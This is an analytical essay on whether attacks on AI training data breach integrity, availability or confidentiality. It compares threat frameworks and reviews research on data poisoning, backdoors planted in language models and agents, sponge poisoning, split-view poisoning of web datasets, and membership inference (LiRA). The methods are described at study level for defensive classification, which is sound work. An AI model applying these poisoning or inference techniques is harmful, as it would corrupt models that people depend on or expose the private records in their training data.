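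The entry for tampering with the trained model is also odd, because the attack that Mauri and Damiani describe there is a slowdown. Someone with remote access to the platform moves the model from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, which doubles its response time, so its predictions are out of date when they arrive. NIST's taxonomy classes this kind of attack, called an energy-latency attack, under availability. Mauri and Damiani also list denial of service as a threat to the model, but they discuss the slowdown under tampering, presumably because the attacker has to interfere with how the model runs. Even with a fixed list of threats, an analyst has to choose whether to name an attack after what the attacker does or after its effect.

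### The mappings of the OWASP AI Exchange and ENISA

The OWASP AI Exchange is a continuously revised online guide to AI threats and controls, separate from OWASP's list of risks for language models. The August 2026 version of its *AI Security Overview* combines the two ways of mapping. It names three goals of attackers: to disclose information, to deceive users and to disrupt operations. It then arranges threats in a matrix by the asset they harm and the property that the asset loses.

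This matrix lists training data as an asset with one property, confidentiality. The threats to it are leaks during development, disclosure in a model's output, model inversion and membership inference. This grouping has an advantage over NIST's index because the custodian can see different routes to the same data side by side. For example, someone who breaks into the clinic's server and someone who queries its model may both be after the same patient's record.

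The matrix lists data poisoning as a threat to the integrity of the model's behaviour. It has no separate row for the integrity or availability of the training data, so a custodian worried about deleted records has to look under generic threats, listed as "Any asset, CIA" (confidentiality, integrity and availability).

An older version of the OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, from May 2024, helps to explain this arrangement. It recommends protecting the integrity of training data to prevent poisoning, for example by storing a hash of each item (a short code calculated from its contents) and regularly checking that the item still matches its hash. But it describes the impact of poisoning as a loss of integrity in the model's behaviour. On this view, the clinic protects the file because of what could happen to the model. That is a sensible way to organise controls, though it leaves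 the custodian without a name for the damage if she discovers the flipped labels before the next training run.

The classification of indiscriminate poisoning isn't entirely consistent either. In the 2026 version, the goal of disruption includes making a model behave badly to disturb normal operations. The contractor who flips 300 labels to make the triage model useless seems to fit that description, and disruption counts as a loss of availability. But the matrix puts all poisoning of training data under integrity, and the only threat it lists under the availability of the model's behaviour is exhaustion of the system's resources. The 2024 version separates backdoors from sabotage, which affects ordinary inputs and can interrupt a business, but it also puts both under integrity.

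The Exchange is more thorough about data that a language model looks up while answering a question, such as a company's internal documents. It treats each collection of such data as an asset with its own needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its reasons are that these collections often change more frequently than training data, contain less carefully chosen material and come from many contributors. Those are good reasons for closer attention, but they don't explain why training data should have only one of the three properties.

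ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, follows a method closer to STRIDE-AI in *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), with the same six groups of assets. ENISA first decides which properties a system should have, then describes the system, identifies the critical assets and asks how each could fail. It leaves the last step, checking whether the system is vulnerable, mostly to later work on particular uses. The report lists 74 threats, with the assets each one affects and the properties it may harm.

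The main difference is in how ENISA treats properties other than confidentiality, integrity and availability. It assesses the impact on those three, then derives the rest from them. For example, authenticity and non-repudiation may suffer when integrity does, and authorisation may suffer when confidentiality and integrity do. This saves work and agrees with FIPS 199. It would be less helpful in the solar case, where the signatures protected the source of the readings but not the labels. An analyst who recorded both only as "integrity" would have to look more closely to find that gap.

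ENISA also counts accidental damage, equipment failures, disasters and legal action as threats, as well as deliberate abuse. It therefore includes an employee who corrupts a training set by mistake as well as one who sabotages it. The 2024 version of the OWASP guide, by contrast, treats false data that gets into a training set by accident as outside the scope of security. ENISA's choice is more practical for a custodian, who will have to repair the file whether the damage was deliberate or accidental. According to Mauri and Damiani, ENISA followed up in 2021 with *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, which analyses threats such as data poisoning and lists controls from the research literature.

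*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, May 2026) presents an unrelated framework with the same name and does not cite Mauri and Damiani. It adapts STRIDE to generative AI by replacing each threat with a typical attack. Tampering becomes data or model poisoning, information disclosure becomes model inversion, and denial of service becomes resource exhaustion. These substitutions are easy to remember, but they leave no obvious place for attacks that copy or delete the training file.

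Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their framework on one chatbot in an isolated test environment. They tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and the share that succeeded fell from 80 to 15 per cent after they added defences. All the attacks came through the chatbot's inputs, so the test provides no evidence about how well the framework handles attacks on training data.

### When availability means useful outputs

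STRIDE-AI begins with a list of data assets, but Mauri and Damiani define most of its properties by what the model does. Authenticity means that the model verifiably produced a given output, and non-repudiation means that nobody can deny that it did. Authorisation concerns who may send inputs to the model and receive its answers. Availability means that, given inputs, "the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise". Only the definition of integrity, that unauthorised third parties can't change or add to the information, clearly covers a file on a server.

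These definitions are hard to apply to the assets. Mauri and Damiani list availability among the properties of raw data, but raw data doesn't compute anything, so it is unclear what its availability would be. Suppose ransomware encrypts the clinic's file while the triage model keeps running on another server. The model's outputs are as useful as before, so by this definition no availability has been lost, even though the clinic can't train a new model.

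The opposite problem arises with labelled data. Mauri and Damiani list only authenticity and integrity as its properties, but they say that an attacker who adds masses of random records is targeting availability, because no model trained on the result will produce anything meaningful. An analyst could therefore use the same row of their table to record either tampering, based on the listed properties, or denial of service, based on the cited attack. NIST and OWASP disagree about indiscriminate poisoning in much the same way.

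The definition of integrity also has a gap, because it mentions only unauthorised third parties. It leaves out the clinic's contractor, who has permission to enter labels, and the company that publishes its own biased data to harm its competitors. This might be why Mauri and Damiani don't assign integrity to raw data, although it doesn't explain the attacker in the same entry who modifies the data stealthily.

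Defining availability by usefulness has some merit. People collect training data so that a model can learn from it, and a file full of random labels doesn't serve that purpose even if everyone can open it. FIPS 199 refers to the "use" of information as well as access to it. Mauri and Damiani tie their definition to the setting in which people use the model, so its answers have to serve their intended purpose. On that view, a triage model that ranks patients at random is unavailable in the sense that matters to a doctor.

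But if the clinic accepts this definition for its training file, it has to train a model before it can tell whether the file is available. It then loses the main advantage of starting from the data, which was that the custodian could assess the damage straight away. The simplest fix is to define each property separately for each asset. The file is available if staff can open it and train on it when they need to, and the model is available if doctors can get usable answers from it. Ransomware on the server then breaches the availability of the file, and the contractor's 300 flipped labels breach its integrity. The model's availability has a separate entry.

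The analyst still needs to answer that question to decide how serious the attack is. Mauri and Damiani gave tampering with the solar training data a damage score of 7, the highest in their table. Flipping a label does not physically harm the plant, so the score makes sense only if it includes the effects of what the model might then predict and which repairs the staff might fail to make.

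## Whether corrupting or withholding data breaches integrity or availability

The clinic can record the contractor's 300 flipped labels as a loss of integrity in its file, but it must also classify the effect on the triage model. NIST would call that effect a loss of availability, while OWASP and Siva Kumar and colleagues would call it a loss of integrity. Attacks that delete data or lock it away clearly make the file less available, but a model trained on what remains may give some patients wrong answers, which suggests a loss of integrity.

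### Comparing models trained on clean and poisoned data

Part of this disagreement is about facts that an experiment can establish. An analyst trains one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, with everything else the same. The analyst then measures both models' error rates on a fair sample of all inputs, and again on only the inputs that the attacker chose. The damage is the difference between the models:

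D(all) = poisoned model's error − clean model's error, on all inputs

D(chosen) = poisoned model's error − clean model's error, on the attacker's chosen inputs

The table below shows what the clinic might find for three attacks by the contractor. The figures are invented.

| Attack | Error on all referrals, clean and poisoned | Error on chosen referrals, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 300 flipped labels | 8%, 35% | 8%, 35% |
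| Five records resembling one man | 8%, 8% | 5%, 90% |
| Rare referral code in 20 records | 8%, 8% | 8%, 95% |

The contractor who flips labels targets every referral, so the two columns are the same for that attack. D(all) is large, which fits NIST's description of an attack on availability. For the other two attacks, D(all) is about zero and D(chosen) is large, which fits NIST's description of targeted poisoning and backdoors as attacks on integrity.

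Training involves random choices, so two models can differ even if they learned from the same file. The analyst therefore needs several models of each kind. After a real incident, the custodian may have no clean copy to train on. She also won't know which inputs the attacker chose, so she could find that D(all) is near zero and wrongly conclude that nothing has happened.

### Two attacks on a spam filter

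Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made this kind of comparison in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using SpamBayes, a popular filter that labels each email as spam, legitimate or unsure. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all its incoming mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email, but every email they send is labelled as spam in the training data.

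SpamBayes gives each word w a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam):

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. If "meeting" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of 5,000 spam emails, its score is about 0.09. If an attacker then sends 101 emails containing "meeting", the score rises to about 0.68. The filter smooths these word scores and combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole email. By default, it treats an email as legitimate if that score is at most 0.15 and as spam if it is above 0.9.

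In the dictionary attack, the attacker does this to almost every word by filling each email with a whole dictionary. The most effective practical version used 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because people's emails contain slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on.

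The attacker controlled 1 per cent of the emails but a much larger share of the text. When attack emails made up 2 per cent of the total, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A custodian who checked the size of incoming emails might well notice them, although Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt to such checks.

The focused attack is meant to block one email. For example, a company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing the names of a rival's products and staff, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and attacked each one separately, starting from an inbox of 5,000 emails. They used 300 attack emails, 6 per cent of 5,000 (the paper gives 16 per cent). When the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target, the filter changed its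 classification of 60 per cent of the targets.

Nelson and colleagues class both attacks as breaches of availability, because in both cases the filter keeps legitimate mail from its recipient. The dictionary attack has a large D(all), so NIST's taxonomy would give it the same label. But the focused attack is a form of targeted poisoning, which NIST puts under integrity. The two labels describe the same filter behaviour but different assets, so an analyst can record both by naming the asset each applies to. The email has lost availability because the customer can't see the rival's bid, and the model has lost integrity because it misclassified that email.

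A spammer may also use the dictionary attack to make the filter useless, hoping that the victim will switch it off and let all the spam through. Barreno and colleagues would call harmful mail getting through a breach of integrity, so an attacker can breach availability in order to breach integrity.

The defences support labelling attacks by effect more clearly than the labels do. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that excludes any training record that makes the results much worse, which amounts to measuring D(all) for each email. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of a test set of 50. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A simple threshold therefore caught all the dictionary emails and rejected none of the ordinary spam, although the experiment was small. The same defence could not distinguish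 focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because a focused attack affects an email that has not yet arrived.

### How much damage makes a model unavailable

A spam filter that loses a third of legitimate mail is nearly useless, but one that loses 2 per cent is only annoying. If poisoned models worked well up to a certain amount of poison and then suddenly failed, analysts could use that amount as the boundary between integrity and availability.

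Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how the damage to language models grows with the share of poisoned training data. For each share ε, they trained a poisoned model and a clean one with the same design, amount of data and training schedule. They then measured both models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Their measure of damage is the relative increase:

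Δ(ε) = perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1

This is a version of D(all), and it approximately followed a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how much damage small amounts of poison do. Halder and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, a should be 2. A small share ε of poisoned data moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the loss is nearly flat, so the loss rises only with the square of that distance. Doubling the poison would then quadruple the damage, and a tiny amount would do almost none.

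In their experiments, the exponent was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare, extreme examples, which account for much of what a model needs to learn. In a simplified model of this situation, they derive two exponents from a number q, which is smaller when extreme examples are more common. If clean data is plentiful compared with the number of things to learn, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. If it is scarce, the exponent is q / (q + 2). For q = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, a clinic that removed half of the poison would still have about 70 per cent of the damage.

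Small amounts of poison do more harm in the scarce case because there may be few true records on the same subject to outweigh a false one. If only three of the clinic's patients have a certain rare condition, one false record about it could matter more than one about ordinary chest pain. The exact results apply only to the simplified model, though, and Halder and colleagues have not yet established the assumptions that connect it to language models, which they leave to future work.

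A power law is smooth, so the owner has to choose the point at which a faulty model counts as unavailable. The clinic might decide that the triage model is unavailable if it misranks more than 15 per cent of referrals in a monthly test, because the doctors would then go back to sorting by hand. A clinic with fewer doctors might tolerate more errors, so the same attack could be classified differently there.

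Some researchers avoid the problem by putting all poisoning under integrity. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, do so even for attacks that ruin a model. In federated learning, for example, participants train a shared model on their own devices and send in changes to its parameters instead of their data. One participant's faulty changes can make the whole model unusable, but Mo and colleagues still class this as an attack on the integrity of the training process. They leave availability out of their survey because it has attracted little attention in machine learning. They think this is probably because the problems are so similar to those of conventional systems.

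Their choice suits their subject, which is hardware that protects a computation from the rest of the machine and lets others verify what code is running. Such hardware could help the clinic prove that it trained the model as promised. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a departure from the promised process lowers accuracy by 2 or 40 percentage points. But a doctor who needs a working triage model today cares mainly about the size of that drop.

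### A backdoor that causes a denial of service

Causing a large D(all) requires poisoning a large share of the training data. Halder and colleagues poisoned larger shares than researchers who study backdoors, because they wanted to degrade the whole model. An attacker who only wants to make the model useless on certain inputs can poison much less.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Most earlier poisoning research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues instead used the same numbers of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500) for every model size. Each document began with ordinary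 text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

They tested each model by giving it the beginnings of 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the text it generated. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had noticeably deteriorated. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 for every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

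This result is compatible with the theoretical limit that Papernot and colleagues cite, in which the share of altered data determines how much error an attacker can force, because that limit concerns errors on all inputs. The 250 documents affect only inputs that contain the trigger. Probably almost no clean document contains it, so more clean data does little to correct what the model has learned about it. The share of poisoned data matters for D(all), but for D(chosen) the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more.

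Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack. Its mechanism is a backdoor, which Vassilev and colleagues list under integrity, and its effect on anyone whose input contains the trigger is that the model stops being of use. How much availability is lost overall depends on how often the trigger appears:

share of answers lost = share of inputs with the trigger × share of those on which the attack works

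Suppose the clinic uses a language model to summarise referral letters. If the trigger phrase is in one letter out of 10,000, the clinic loses at most 0.01 per cent of its summaries and may never notice. If the attacker gets the phrase into the partner hospital's letter template, the clinic could lose the summaries for all of that hospital's patients overnight. The model is the same in both cases. It seems best to record a loss of the model's integrity from when it is trained, and a loss of availability if and when the trigger appears in many letters.

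Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and they did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had spread the poisoned data through the training data.

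*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) filled part of this gap. Hu and colleagues poisoned at most 0.1 per cent of the data for the first stage of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor survived, and in the largest models it could make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. It worked better in larger models, though even the largest had only 4 billion parameters. Reducing the share of poison made the attack much weaker but did not eliminate it, so a more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents than producing gibberish does.

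Hu and colleagues also compared their poisoned models with clean ones on standard tests after the first stage of training. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean model 58.3 per cent, so D(all) was roughly zero and a developer who relied on ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong. The mechanism resembles the one in the gibberish attack, but the agent remains available and does something harmful. An analyst who recorded only "backdoor" would not distinguish the two attacks, although the gibberish attack calls for a way to keep the service running and this one calls for strict limits on which commands the agent may run.

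A custodian may also struggle to find such documents in the data. In one of Hu and colleagues' designs, the poison was ordinary prose. They also cite work from 2026 by Bouaziz and others, who planted a backdoor without the trigger appearing explicitly in the training data, and by Graf and others, who found that poisoned content can enter the data through realistic methods of collecting web text.

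### Accurate answers that arrive late

An attack can also leave both D(all) and D(chosen) at about zero and still reduce availability. Many chips that run neural networks save energy by skipping calculations in which one of the numbers is zero. Sponge poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network so that fewer of its internal values are zero. The chip then does more calculations for every input, so answers take longer or use more energy, but their accuracy hardly changes.

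In its original form, the attack requires control over some of the updates to the model during training, which an attacker might have if the victim has outsourced the training. It is therefore not data poisoning in the strict sense of adding or altering records. Tampering with the records alone might have a similar effect. If someone filled the clinic's fine-tuning data with needlessly long summaries, the language model would probably learn to write long ones, which would take longer and cost more to generate.

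To detect either attack, the analyst has to compare how much time and energy the clean and poisoned models need per answer. FIPS 199 refers to "timely" access, so a serious delay counts as a loss of availability. The label is less certain under STRIDE-AI, which defines a model as available if it computes useful outputs, because a correct answer that comes late may or may not be useful. A triage model that takes two seconds longer does no harm, but a heart monitor that patients wear at home could run out of battery overnight if its model needs more energy.

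Sponge poisoning is also a problem for people who put all poisoning under integrity. They could argue that it makes the model behave in a way its owners did not want, but so does every successful attack on a model's behaviour, and such a broad label would not help the clinic choose between testing for accuracy and testing for speed.

### Deleted and encrypted records

An intruder who deletes the clinic's file or encrypts it for ransom harms the file at once, but harms the triage model only later, when the clinic needs to retrain it and can't. An organisation that retrains its spam filter every week would notice the effect on the filter within days, because spammers change their wording, while the clinic might not notice any effect on its model for a year.

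Partial deletion is harder to classify, because a model can still learn from the remaining records. Besides the clean and poisoned models, the analyst needs a third, trained only on the records that the attacker left alone. If the model trained on the attacked file does about as well as the third model, the attacker has in effect only withheld data. If it does worse, the attacker has taught it something false. For the contractor's flipped labels, the third model would train on the other 700 records. It might misrank 9 per cent of referrals, against 35 per cent for the poisoned model, so most of the damage would come from the false labels and very little from the loss of 300 true ones.

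After a deletion, the attacked file contains exactly the untouched records, so by this measure deletion is always withholding. It can still be as precise as targeted poisoning. Suppose the file includes 45 women under 50 and an intruder deletes 40 of their records. Every remaining record would be true, with the right label and a valid signature, but the model could start to rank young women with heart failure as routine. Few such patients would appear in the clinic's overall accuracy test, so D(all) might be close to zero.

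Signing each record separately would meet the clinic's earlier requirement to detect any label changed since the cardiologist approved the file, but it would not reveal that records had been removed. For that, the clinic would also need a signed list of all the records that should be in the file. The list is an integrity control, even though the attacker only removed data. A backup would let the clinic restore the 40 records, but only after someone noticed they were missing.

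After a ransomware attack, the clinic needs the same two controls in a different order. It first restores access to the file from a backup. But an intruder who could encrypt the file could probably also edit it, and may have changed some labels weeks earlier, so the latest backups could contain those changes too. Before training on the restored file, the clinic should therefore compare it with the version the cardiologist approved.

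### Data that owners spoil on purpose

Some people make their own data useless for training. An artist who posts pictures online may want people to see them but not want a company to train an image generator on them.

One method is to turn the pictures into "unlearnable examples". The artist's software adds a pattern to each picture that is too slight for people to notice, but a model can match the picture to its label by the pattern alone, so it learns very little about what the picture shows. When only some of the pictures in a data set have such patterns, a model can still learn from the others. The result tends to be similar to training without the protected pictures, so this counts as withholding by the comparison with a third model.

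Nightshade, a tool by Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, corrupts training data rather than just withholding it. For example, it alters a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but a model registers features of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pictures may draw cats when users ask for dogs, which is a worse result than if the artist had posted nothing. According to Shan and colleagues, a moderate number of attacks on different subjects can also damage the model so broadly that it no longer produces meaningful images. The tool can therefore cause damage that NIST classifies under integrity and, when used on more subjects, damage that NIST classifies under availability.

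The analyst has to say whose integrity or availability is at stake before either label makes sense. From the company's point of view, its model has lost integrity, but the artist sees nothing wrong with the pictures, which the artist had every right to change. If the company checked the files, it would find that nobody had tampered with them since publication.

It is also doubtful whether the company has lost availability of the pictures. Availability normally means access for people who are entitled to it, and Shan and colleagues intended their tool against companies that ignore artists' requests not to collect their work. A company with no right to train on the pictures has no claim to reliable access to them. But if the clinic had paid a photo library for 5,000 heart scans and the library had secretly run them through a similar tool, the clinic would have lost something it was entitled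 to use.

The same reasoning applies to tools that remove the protection. In 2025 Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which learns to recognise and remove the alterations that Nightshade and similar tools make. This restores the integrity of the data for a company with a licence for the pictures, but it is an attack on an artist who had refused permission, because it defeats the only restriction on use that the artist could enforce. Authorisation is the STRIDE property closest to what the artist loses. Confidentiality hardly describes the loss, since the pictures were already public.

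### Web addresses that change hands

Many large collections of training pictures are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the pictures. The person who compiled the list may have checked the pictures carefully, but someone who downloads them two years later gets whatever is at those addresses by then. Carlini and colleagues named an attack that exploits this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023).

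The attack begins with a loss of availability. The owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, the domain expires, and the pictures on the site disappear. The collection is now slightly smaller, but everything left in it is genuine. An attacker then buys the domain and puts different pictures at the old addresses. The links work again, so a check that counted working links would show that availability had improved, but the collection has lost integrity because the original pictures have been replaced.

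According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures, for around 60 dollars. Even that small share could still be harmful, because the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share, although Souly and colleagues tested text rather than pictures.

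Text collections have a similar weakness. Souly and colleagues report an estimate by Carlini's group that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public collection of training text. The attacker would not have to break into anything, since the public may edit Wikipedia. Like the patient's lie on the clinic's form, the change would be improper but not clearly unauthorised.

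To prevent split-view poisoning, the compiler can publish a hash of each picture with its address, so that anyone who downloads the picture can reject it if its hash has changed. This works because an attacker can't in practice make a different picture with the same hash. But the hash also changes if a website resizes its pictures or saves them in another format. Suppose the clinic downloads 10,000 public heart scans and 1,000 fail the check, of which 50 come from an attacker and 950 are harmless new versions. If the clinic rejects all 1,000, it restores the integrity of the collection but loses 950 good scans.

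Whether that is a good trade depends on which scans the clinic loses. If most of the 950 come from one hospital that updated its website, the clinic may lose nearly all its examples from that region, and the model may do worse on similar patients. A careful clinic would check whether the rejected scans differ from the rest before training the model. It might also keep a verified copy of the whole collection from the start, which would protect both integrity and availability but need more storage and might raise copyright and privacy problems.

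A hash also can't reveal poison that was already there when the compiler made the list. For that, developers can use filters that look for suspicious examples, but these also remove clean data. *SAGE* (2026) tested several filters on a collection called Tiny ImageNet, which contained 250 poisoned pictures. For one type of attack, the paper's new filter, also called SAGE, removed 187 pictures on average, of which 126 were poisoned, or about half of the poison. An older filter, Deep k-NN, removed 220, of which 78 were poisoned. Another, EPIC, removed about 40,000, of which 87 were poisoned. A developer who used EPIC here would lose a great deal of data and still have most of the poison in the collection.

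### Measurements that could settle the label

Judging a breach by the state of the data lets the custodian record flipped labels, missing patient records or a failed hash check without waiting for a model. This works less well for the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. People may publish what they like on their own web pages, no file has changed since it was approved, and the documents are a tiny fraction of the training data. They count as an attack because of what the model does after learning from them.

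People who classify attacks by their effect on the model can better judge how serious an attack is, but they are less justified in putting each type of attack in a single category, because the effects of one type can vary. Label flipping can cause a few errors or ruin a model, and a backdoor can deny a service to one person or to thousands.

Naming the asset resolves some of the remaining disagreement, which is only about words. The rest depends on evidence that researchers could collect. Studies of poisoning could report the error on all inputs, the error on the chosen inputs, the time per answer and the results of a model trained without the affected records. Few report all four, so readers often can't tell whether an attack withheld information or taught the model something false. Researchers could also watch how people use faulty models. If doctors stop consulting a triage model once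 it misranks one patient in ten, that error rate is a better boundary for availability than any figure a security analyst might choose without observing users. And someone with access to a commercial model would need to repeat the backdoor experiments at full scale, because the largest models Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and none of their models had gone through the training that turns a language model into a product.

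## Whether inference from a model breaches the confidentiality of its training data

Some attackers want to find out what a model has learned, rather than change it by poisoning. Suppose a thief copies the clinic's 1,000 records, while the insurance company's employee only sends queries to the triage model. Both may come to believe that a certain woman has heart disease. The thief has breached the file's confidentiality by any definition, but the employee has never opened the file and can say only that her record was probably in it. Researchers disagree about what to call the employee's attack, and sometimes about whether it works.

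### Theft of stored training data

Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed a breach in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of victims. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, which Mercor has not confirmed.

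It is unclear how much of this was training data. Biometric Update cites a Fortune report that the attackers may have reached data sets used by Mercor's clients. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes a sample of the allegedly stolen material, which included videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and contractors filed five lawsuits over the possible exposure of details such as their Social Security numbers.

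If the attackers did take clients' data sets, they breached confidentiality, whether or not anyone trained or queried a model. The theft could violate the contractors' privacy and reveal the clients' trade secrets about how they train their models. Someone who inferred the same facts from a finished model could cause either kind of harm, which is one reason for the later disagreement over names.

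### Membership inference with a likelihood ratio

The simplest membership inference attack relies on the lower loss that models tend to have on their training records. An attacker who has a record guesses that it was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. Vassilev and colleagues describe this attack, by Yeom and others, as one of the most efficient and widely used.

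The trouble is that some records are easy. A 75-year-old with chest pain and a previous heart attack is such a typical urgent case that the model will probably have a low loss on his record even if it has never seen it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), by Carlini and others, deals with this by estimating what the loss on a particular record would be in each case:

1. The attacker collects a pool of records similar to the clinic's and adds the woman's record to it. The attacker then trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so about half of them learn from her record.
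2. The attacker gives her record to every reference model and notes the loss.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that learned from her record and another to the losses of those that didn't.
4. The attacker gives her record to the clinic's model and calculates how much better the first curve explains the result:

Λ = likelihood of this loss if her record was in the file / likelihood of this loss if it was not

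5. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that her record was in the file.

Suppose the reference models that learned from the woman's record average a loss of 0.4 on it, and the others average 0.7. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the clinic's model has a loss of 0.45, Λ is about 20. For the 75-year-old, the two curves would nearly coincide, so Λ would be close to 1 and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

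If the employee initially put the chance that the applicant was in the file at 1 per cent, a ratio of 20 raises it to about 17 per cent, not 95 per cent. LiRA also requires the applicant's full record, not just her age and blood pressure, along with similar records for training the reference models and a target model that gives confidence scores with its answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that other attacks can work with only the predicted labels.

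### Why the false-positive rate should be low

The threshold determines two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in the file whom the attacker correctly identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people outside the file whom the attacker wrongly places in it.

Suppose the insurer has 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 are in the clinic's file. An attack with a TPR of 50 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent would flag 50 patients and 990 other people, so only about one in twenty of those flagged would be a patient. An attack with a TPR of 20 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent would flag 20 patients and about 10 other people. The second attack is a much greater threat to the patients it finds, because about two-thirds of the people it flags are patients.

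Researchers often instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises the attack's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random record from the training data gets a higher score than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC is an average, an attack with a modest AUC may still identify a few people's records as training data with near certainty.

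### Strong attacks on language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation to use on language models, because the attacker has to train many of them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained the models needed to find out whether earlier membership inference attacks on language models had failed because they were weak or because no such attack can work.

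They trained more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They trained each model on a random half of a larger pool of documents, so chance alone decided which documents were members. Most experiments used 128 reference models, since doubling the number to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent.

The attack clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When the models went through the data once, with the amount of data in proportion to their size, the AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and only 0.553 for the largest model. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less computation could achieve in the same setting. Commercial models are far larger, and the experiments don't give a simple rule for extrapolating to them. Larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of data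 was fixed, but there was no steady trend when the data grew with the model.

Repeated passes through the training data made a clearer difference. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same design with two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose to 0.744. In another experiment, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. At very low false-positive rates, however, the additional passes didn't help the attacker and sometimes made the attack less successful. The clinic's algorithm goes through its 1,000 records many times, so the clinic can take little reassurance from the low figures for a single pass.

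The attack's results for individual documents were also unstable. For many documents they were close to chance, and they could change if the models were trained on the same data in a different order. Longer documents and those used late in training tended to be easier to identify. An auditor who runs the attack once can therefore draw some conclusions about the file as a whole, but should be cautious about claiming that a particular person's data was used in training.

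### Tests that compared old text with new text

Before this study, several papers had reported much better results, with AUCs of about 0.8, for attacks that need less computation. They mostly tested the attacks on models whose training data other people had chosen. For documents that couldn't have been in the training data, researchers used text from after the developer stopped collecting data.

Old and new texts differ in other ways, though. If a clinic used its 2022 patients as members and its 2025 patients as non-members, an attacker could tell them apart by a blood test that doctors introduced in 2024. The attack would score well even if the model had leaked nothing.

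Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, checked six data sets for this problem with a simple classifier that only counted words and had no access to the language model. They found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. If the two groups can be told apart without the model, an attack's success at separating them is not evidence that the attack works.

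In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested Min-K% Prob, an attack that uses the probabilities a model gives to the words in a text. The original test of the attack used articles from before and after 2023, but Maini and colleagues used random subsets of one collection, the Pile, which contained both training text and text that the developers had held back. The attack's AUC varied between 0.4 and 0.7, and no attack they tested worked on every part of the collection.

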